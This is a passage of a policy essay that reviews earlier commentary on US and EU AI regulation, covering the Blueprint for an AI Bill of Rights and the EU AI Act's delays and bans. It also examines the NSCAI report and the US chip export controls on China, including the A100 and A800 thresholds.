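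Agencies also received a separate request to explain how their legal powers might apply to AI, and many never answered. The Environmental Protection Agency replied that it had no relevant authority, although it had regulated air quality models since 1978. Only the health department gave a useful answer, which cited 12 statutes.

Some of these gaps came from a lack of interest, and more pressure from the White House might have closed them. Others came from limits in the law. In an interview with Hendrix (2022), *Unpacking the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, Engler explained that the EEOC could act against an employer that used discriminatory software but not against the company that sold it. The FTC could demand data from companies and look for discrimination, as it had done with payment firms such as Venmo, but the EEOC could not. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who helped write the Blueprint,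 saw a partial way round this because an office in the labour department can set conditions for any company with a federal contract. Engler told VentureBeat, in a passage quoted by Mind Matters (2022), that the Blueprint showed the limits of a voluntary approach.

Congress could have supplied the missing powers by passing the Algorithmic Accountability Act, but it passed neither the 2019 version nor the 2022 one. The bill would have directed the FTC to require large companies to assess the effects of their automated decision systems. Gaumond cited the 2019 version as a US proposal similar to the EU's risk-based approach.

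Lawfare also carried the opposite complaint. On *The Cyberlaw Podcast* on 12 October, Stewart Baker (2022) argued that the Blueprint would end up imposing racial and gender quotas on much of American life. Nick Weaver disagreed on the same episode and called AI a source of second-hand racism and sexism, which would persist until people forced algorithms to explain their results. Baker's fear and Engler's hope both depended on agencies acting on a document they were free to ignore.

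### The AI Act after 2021

Gaumond expected the EU's institutions to take at least two to three years to agree on the law, which would then apply two years later. This was a good forecast. The EU published the final Act on 12 July 2024, just over three years after her article, and set 2 August 2026 as its general starting date.

The high-risk rules, which take up most of her explainer, will apply much later. Those for stand-alone systems will apply from 2 December 2027 and those for AI inside regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. The EU changed the dates in an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

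Missing standards were one of the main reasons for the delay. A company that follows the official standards is legally presumed to comply with the Act. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for them in May 2023. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had finished one standard, on quality management. Engler's warning about the sudden burden on standards bodies was the most accurate prediction about the EU in any of these articles.

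None of the three articles predicted the Act's chapter on general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots. The original four levels sort systems by what people use them for. That works for a program that scores loan applications, but the same language model can draft letters and mark exams. EU legislators therefore added separate duties for these models, based on their capabilities. The duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026. The chapter covers companies such as OpenAI and Google, so the Act is less lenient on Big Tech than MacCarthy and Propp feared.

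Legislators also fixed other faults. Article 26 of the final Act requires organisations to tell people when they use stand-alone high-risk systems in decisions about them. The four bans that Gaumond described have become nine. One new ban covers emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, which many observers had wanted to outlaw because they thought the science was bad. Another covers the untargeted scraping of faces from the internet to build recognition databases, which is how Clearview built its database. The ninth, on apps that make sexual images of people without their consent, came into force this month through the same amending law that delayed the high-risk rules.

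### The Brussels effect

Gaumond expected the Act to strongly influence American developers through the Brussels effect, the spread of EU rules to firms and countries outside the EU. She cited the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), as a precedent. Nearly 120 countries had passed privacy laws inspired by EU rules, and companies such as Google and Netflix had adopted a single privacy policy for all their users.

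Her account conflated the Act's legal reach with the Brussels effect. The Act applies to foreign companies whose systems produce results for use in the EU, so an American firm has to obey it for European customers. The Brussels effect occurs only when the firm also follows the Act for all its other customers. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives reasons to expect this: many of these firms also serve other markets, and the EU's rules would probably be stricter than those elsewhere, so one compliant product could be sold anywhere.

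Whether a firm does so depends on the cost of keeping two versions. A single privacy policy for the whole world is cheap, but a company that sells hiring software may find it just as easy to document and monitor its European product separately. Engler told Hendrix that uses such as hiring, education and health care were still fairly local, but that platforms such as LinkedIn, which operates in both markets, would gradually make them a trade issue.

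MacCarthy and Propp were right that the United States would not copy the EU's structure of general rules and assessments before sale. By late 2025, CEPA's *Is the Brussels Effect Fading?* had argued that the EU was instead drifting towards the American approach. It also reported that the US commerce secretary had made relief from steel and aluminium tariffs depend on further changes to EU digital rules.

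In a later Lawfare article, *The European Union Changes Course on Digital Legislation*, MacCarthy and Propp (2025) attributed the change mainly to Europe's own worries about falling behind. Within weeks of proposing the delays, the Commission fined the social network X €120 million and opened new investigations of Meta and Google, which is decent evidence that it was not giving in to Washington. They also stressed that the proposed delay left the duties on high-risk systems intact. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, agreed that little of substance had changed but saw this as the failure, because she thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and Brussels only gave itself more time.

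It is too early to call Gaumond wrong about those systems. Companies have little reason to adopt the EU's rules worldwide a year before they have to follow them in Europe.

### What became of the Blueprint

For *Who Followed the Blueprint?*, Lage, Pruitt and Arnold (2024) searched the public records of the 15 federal departments for signs of the Blueprint's influence, starting a year after the White House released it. They judged its impact to be "limited to non-existent". Only five departments had mentioned it by name. Twelve had done work that matched at least one of its principles, but much of that work had begun earlier or had another cause, such as an executive order or the public concern that followed ChatGPT.

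This counts against the Blueprint but only partly against Engler, who had always said that the agencies' own work mattered more. Agencies did complete some of that work. The education department published its report in May 2023. In September 2023 the Department of Homeland Security issued a directive on face recognition that required safeguards for privacy and civil rights, which partly filled the gap in policing. The study also left out independent agencies, which were responsible for three of the six items on Engler's list. Its records could not show whether officials had followed the Blueprint without saying so.

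The result does more to weaken Engler's argument about coordination. He wanted the White House to push reluctant agencies to act, and the study suggests that orders did this better than advice. For example, the Treasury Department appointed an official responsible for AI as part of its plan to comply with the Trump order on government AI, which had also produced the thin inventory.

But a later president can undo an executive order. Joe Biden issued a much broader one on AI in October 2023, and Trump revoked it on returning to office in January 2025. By the end of that year, MacCarthy and Propp described an American policy of deregulation combined with active help for the industry, including subsidies, tax credits, faster permits and priority access to energy for data centres. Engler had been willing to accept gaps in the rules as long as the government kept adjusting its focus over time.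 He had not considered what would happen to the sectoral approach under a government that wanted fewer rules. The agencies still have the powers Congress gave them, such as those over credit and employment discrimination, but their leaders can choose how vigorously to use them.

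## Competition with China: the NSCAI report and the chip export controls

The Commerce Department moved fast to keep AI chips out of China, while American agencies moved slowly on AI at home. Kannan and Rizvi (2022), in *What's in the Commerce Department's Recent Export Controls*, a Lawfare explainer of 23 November, presented the October 2022 controls as the end of a long-standing US policy of staying a couple of generations ahead of rivals in key technologies. The United States now wanted the largest lead it could get. A generation in chips is one step in manufacturing, usually two or three years, that brings smaller transistors and more computing from the same power.

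Nineteen months before those controls, the NSCAI, Congress's commission on AI and national security, had still recommended a target of the older kind.

### The commission's two generations

The NSCAI had 15 members from technology companies, universities and national security. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, was vice chair. Their *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair* opened the final report with the message that "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". Schmidt and Work wanted the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies to be ready for AI by 2025. The executive summary of the *Final Report* described readiness as shared digital systems, staff who could use them, faster purchasing and less money for weapons ill-suited to a war fought with AI. The commission thought a shortage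 of skilled people was the greatest obstacle, and proposed an academy to train people for government.

The commission said the United States should stay "at least two generations ahead of China" in chips. In remarks at the launch, quoted by the consulting firm WestExec, Work said the country already had such a lead, so the target was to keep it. But the lead depended on Taiwan, because the United States no longer made the most advanced chips. Schmidt and Work warned that a single plant 110 miles from China produced the vast majority of them. If China absorbed Taiwan, Work said, the United States might go from two generations ahead to two behind. The commission therefore wanted perhaps $35 billion of federal money for chipmaking at home.

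Export controls were the lesser part of the plan, which NSCAI's *Blueprint for Action* (2021) sets out in detail. The commission expected controls on algorithms to fail because algorithms were already widely available, but only a few countries could build the machines that make advanced chips. It mainly targeted lithography equipment, which uses light to print circuit patterns on silicon. It wanted the United States, the Netherlands and Japan to adopt a presumption of denial for the best of these machines, refusing export licences unless applicants showed good reason to grant them. Chinese firms would then struggle to build leading-edge plants and to repair the equipment in somewhat older ones.

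The commission proposed much milder controls on the chips themselves. It feared that broad controls on general-purpose chips would badly damage US chip companies and might make the United States less competitive overall. It proposed that sellers of the most powerful AI chips certify that their customers would not use the chips for abuses such as mass surveillance, and report their sales to China every quarter. It conceded that such controls would not stop a determined adversary.

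### Lawfare's summary and Suchman's objection

The clearest mention of the report at Lawfare is a short item in a news summary of 11 March 2021. Lemert and Runde (2021), in *Commission Criticizes Lack of Preparedness; U.S. Likely to Implement Sweeping Rule*, stressed investment in innovation and education at home, and reported that the commission wanted "only tailored restrictions" on exports. They contrasted this with a rule from Donald Trump's first term, about to take effect, that would let the Commerce Department license or block a wide range of technology deals with "foreign adversaries". They also noted that Congress was considering looser limits on supplies to SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, because carmakers were short of chips.

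"Tailored" fits the report's advice on chips but understates how broad its advice on chipmaking machines is. NSCAI's *Technology Protection* recommends controls that slow a rival's efforts to build its own industry, which goes well beyond denying it particular weapons technology. Lemert and Runde also left out the target of a two-generation lead, which Sullivan's speech would soon make the most interesting number in the report. Others gave the report little space too. The Nation's *National Security AI Commission Recommends Ramping Up a Military Tech Race* noted that the national media had paid it little attention while senior officials were reading it with admiration.

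Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Lancaster University, thought the commission had excluded the most basic questions from the discussion. Interviewed by Hendrix (2021) in *AI and National Security*, she doubted that military dominance made Americans safer, and pointed out that the United States already spent as much on defence as the next ten countries together. She also argued that people who describe a situation as an arms race make spending look necessary, and that the spending then helps to create the race. The commissioners included senior people from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, who in her view had an interest in more money for AI.

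The commission's reasoning partly answers this. It argued that cheap commercial AI was becoming available to hostile states, terrorists and criminals, and that human operators could not keep up with machine-run cyberattacks or drone swarms. A country would therefore need AI to defend itself, whatever its wider ambitions. The commission also wanted Washington to seek commitments from Russia and China that only humans could authorise the use of nuclear weapons.

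That is a good argument for having AI, but a weaker one for having a lead of any particular size. A country can keep its defences up to date without holding its rival two generations back. Since both sides can't be ahead, a policy of staying ahead gives the other side a reason to catch up, which is close to what Suchman meant.

### As large a lead as possible

Jake Sullivan, Joe Biden's national security adviser, dropped the two-generation target in a September 2022 speech that Kannan and Rizvi quote. He called the old policy a "sliding scale" on which the United States needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead. For technologies that many others depend on, such as advanced logic and memory chips, he now wanted "as large of a lead as possible".

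The commission's target of "at least" two generations was a minimum, so Sullivan's aim does not strictly contradict it. The larger disagreement was over means. On 7 October the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted sales of the chips themselves. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (BIS, 2022) justifies this by China's use of advanced computing for military planning, surveillance of its citizens, and the design of weapons, including nuclear weapons. It also explains why promises from buyers were no longer enough. China pursues "military-civil fusion", a policy of removing the barriers between civilian companies and the armed forces, so an American seller often cannot tell where a product will end up. If BIS was right about that, the certificates the commission had proposed for AI chips would have given little assurance.

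Allen (2023) studied how US allies saw the controls and called them a reversal of nearly three decades of American trade and technology policy towards China, partly because they did not depend only on the buyer or the intended use of the goods.

### What the rule covered

Sending certain advanced chips, or computers containing them, to China now required a licence. BIS expected about 1,600 more applications a year and would review most of them under a presumption of denial.

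A second control concerned supercomputers, which BIS defined as systems capable of at least 100 petaflops at double precision, or 200 at single precision, within 41,600 cubic feet. A petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second, and 41,600 cubic feet is about the size of a room 65 feet square with a 10-foot ceiling. This control depended on a product's intended use as well as the product itself, so a company that could normally send a replacement part to China without a licence needed one if it knew the part was for a supercomputer.

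BIS also restricted the equipment for making advanced chips. Kannan and Rizvi explain that most of the newly listed machines deposit thin layers of material, such as cobalt or tungsten compounds, on a silicon wafer. Exporters also needed a licence for any other item under US export rules if they knew it was for making chips at a Chinese plant that produced advanced ones.

None of this would have achieved much if it had applied only to goods leaving the United States. An American company may design a chip that a Taiwanese plant makes and ships straight to China. BIS therefore wrote two new versions of the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends US controls to goods made abroad with American technology. Under the version for advanced chips, a foreign-made chip falls under US law if two things are true:

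- It is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or comes from a plant whose major equipment is.
- The exporter knows that it is going to China, or into something that is.

The other version has a similar product test, but it applies only if the exporter knows that the item is for a supercomputer in China. Both versions apply even if the finished product contains no American parts. The chip rule also requires a Chinese company that develops an advanced chip with certain American software to get a US licence before sending the production technology abroad. This makes it much harder for the company to have the chip made at a Taiwanese plant.

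BIS extended a third, existing version of the rule to 28 Chinese organisations. All were already on the Entity List, a register of buyers that the US government considers a security risk, but the change extended US control to many more foreign-made goods sold to them. The organisations included universities, national supercomputing centres and chip designers, as well as SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu, facial recognition companies of the kind that worried Stewart Baker.

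The last control required "US persons", a term that includes American citizens and companies, to get a licence to support the production of advanced chips in China, even when they could not find out what the chips were for and even when the goods involved were not under US control.

Kannan and Rizvi present all this clearly, but three slips make the rule look a little harsher than it was. They write that "many" of the 28 organisations were developing supercomputers for nuclear weapons work, but BIS tied four of them to it. They name the China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation, a huge state company, although the rule lists only one of its research institutes. In their closing discussion, they put all licence applications under a presumption of denial, but they write earlier, more accurately, that BIS would decide case by case on chipmaking items for plants in China owned by companies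 from the United States and certain other countries.

A further slip instead makes the rule seem narrower than it is. They define "support" by US persons as shipping or transferring goods, or helping others to do so, but BIS also included services. The rule could therefore cover an American engineer who maintains a machine in a Chinese chip plant without shipping anything.

### Why the A100 was covered and the A800 was not

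Under the original rule, BIS controlled chips like Nvidia's A100, then widely used to train AI models, only if they reached two thresholds. The first was for a processing score, calculated by multiplying a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. The A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is 312 × 16 = 4,992. The second was for the speed at which the chip exchanges data with other chips.

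| | Threshold | A100 | A800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processing score | 4,800 | 4,992 | 4,992 |
| Link speed, gigabytes per second | 600 | 600 | 400 |
| Covered in October 2022? | Both required | Yes | No |

Nvidia built the A800 for the Chinese market by slowing the links between chips while keeping the same processing speed. The second threshold, on link speed, made sense because developers train a large model on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, and slow links leave processors waiting. But engineers can reduce the waiting by changing how they divide the work. BIS later concluded that the slightly weaker chips offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability", according to CSIS (2025), a Washington think tank.

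In October 2023 BIS extended the controls to many more chips and machines. It dropped the test for link speed, which brought the A800 under the controls. The episode shows how hard it is to turn "as large of a lead as possible" into a regulation, because BIS has to set a threshold and a chip designer can then build a product just below it. The NSCAI had foreseen that officials would have to keep moving any threshold as chips improved.

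On 2 December 2024 the Commerce Department added 140 companies to the Entity List, extended the Foreign Direct Product Rule again and restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need (Allen and Goldston 2025, *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*). Another major update came in January 2025. Policy then loosened in December 2025, when President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200, a chip one generation behind its best, to approved customers in China, with the US government taking 25 percent. That looks much more like the sliding scale than the policy Sullivan replaced it with.

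### Whether the controls helped China's chipmakers

Kannan and Rizvi ended by asking whether the restrictions would cause a "Sputnik moment" and speed up China's efforts to build its own chip industry. They cited a Guardian report that China consumed 75 percent of the world's chips and made only 15 percent, so it had a strong reason to become independent but was still far from doing so.

Reinsch (2024), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, argued that the controls were pushing Chinese firms to develop their own tools and to buy more from countries other than the United States, weakening American technology leadership. By contrast, *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, also from CSIS, starts from the premise that China wanted to end its dependence on foreign chipmaking tools long before Washington expanded its controls. Lemert and Runde's March 2021 news summary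 in Lawfare supports this, describing "indigenous innovation" as a policy that had lasted more than a decade.

The two claims are compatible. A government may already want its own industry but struggle to persuade companies to buy inferior local products, and a foreign ban gives those companies a reason to buy them. The important question is how much faster China has developed its industry than it would have without the ban, and nobody can observe that directly.

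Sales figures help a little. China provided 44 percent of the 2024 revenue of Japan's Tokyo Electron, and 36 percent for both the Dutch company ASML and the American company Applied Materials, according to Caixin Global's *US House Panel Urges Tighter Curbs on Chip Equipment Exports to China* (2025). Two years after the controls, Chinese chipmakers were still expanding with large amounts of foreign equipment, some of it American. Some of those purchases may have been stockpiling in fear of tighter rules, which would fit Reinsch's argument. The sales also suggest that the NSCAI was right to want the cooperation of the Dutch and Japanese governments. In October 2025 a US House committee blamed American, Dutch and Japanese equipment makers for the growth of China's chip industry. The next month, a House subcommittee held a hearing on loopholes in the equipment controls. McGuire, who had worked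 on export policy at the White House, argued there for strengthening the controls in *Protecting the Foundation* (2025).

Oxman (2026) testified to a House subcommittee in April 2026 that China planned to invest $142 billion in chips, which is $67 billion more than the United States provided through the CHIPS and Science Act, its main subsidy law for the industry. Oxman judged that the United States was still ahead but that Chinese firms were becoming more competitive.

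In manufacturing, the gap had hardly changed by 2024. ITIF's *How Innovative Is China in Semiconductors?* (2024) placed SMIC about five years behind TSMC, the leading Taiwanese manufacturer. It also quoted the industry analyst G. Dan Hutcheson, who said Chinese companies were still two generations behind, as they had been five and ten years earlier. If that is right, the United States and its allies had kept the lead that the commission asked for, but in their first two years the controls had not produced the larger lead that Sullivan wanted. The estimate is rough, and equipment controls may take more than two years to show their full effect.

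A lead in chips has also not given America an equal lead in AI. CSIS judged in early 2025 that China's AI industry was still competitive with America's despite years of controls. Some of that industry now uses Chinese chips. Companies can run models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek on Ascend chips from Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. This is progress towards the independence that Kannan and Rizvi asked about, but answering users' requests is less demanding than training a new model because it requires less communication between large numbers of chips.

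American chips have also reached China illegally, and US prosecutors have charged people with smuggling Nvidia chips there. Estimates based on legal sales and Huawei's production will therefore understate what Chinese developers have. The smuggling also suggests that the controls have not yet made China self-sufficient, since buyers would have little reason to take the risk if Huawei could supply enough equally good chips.
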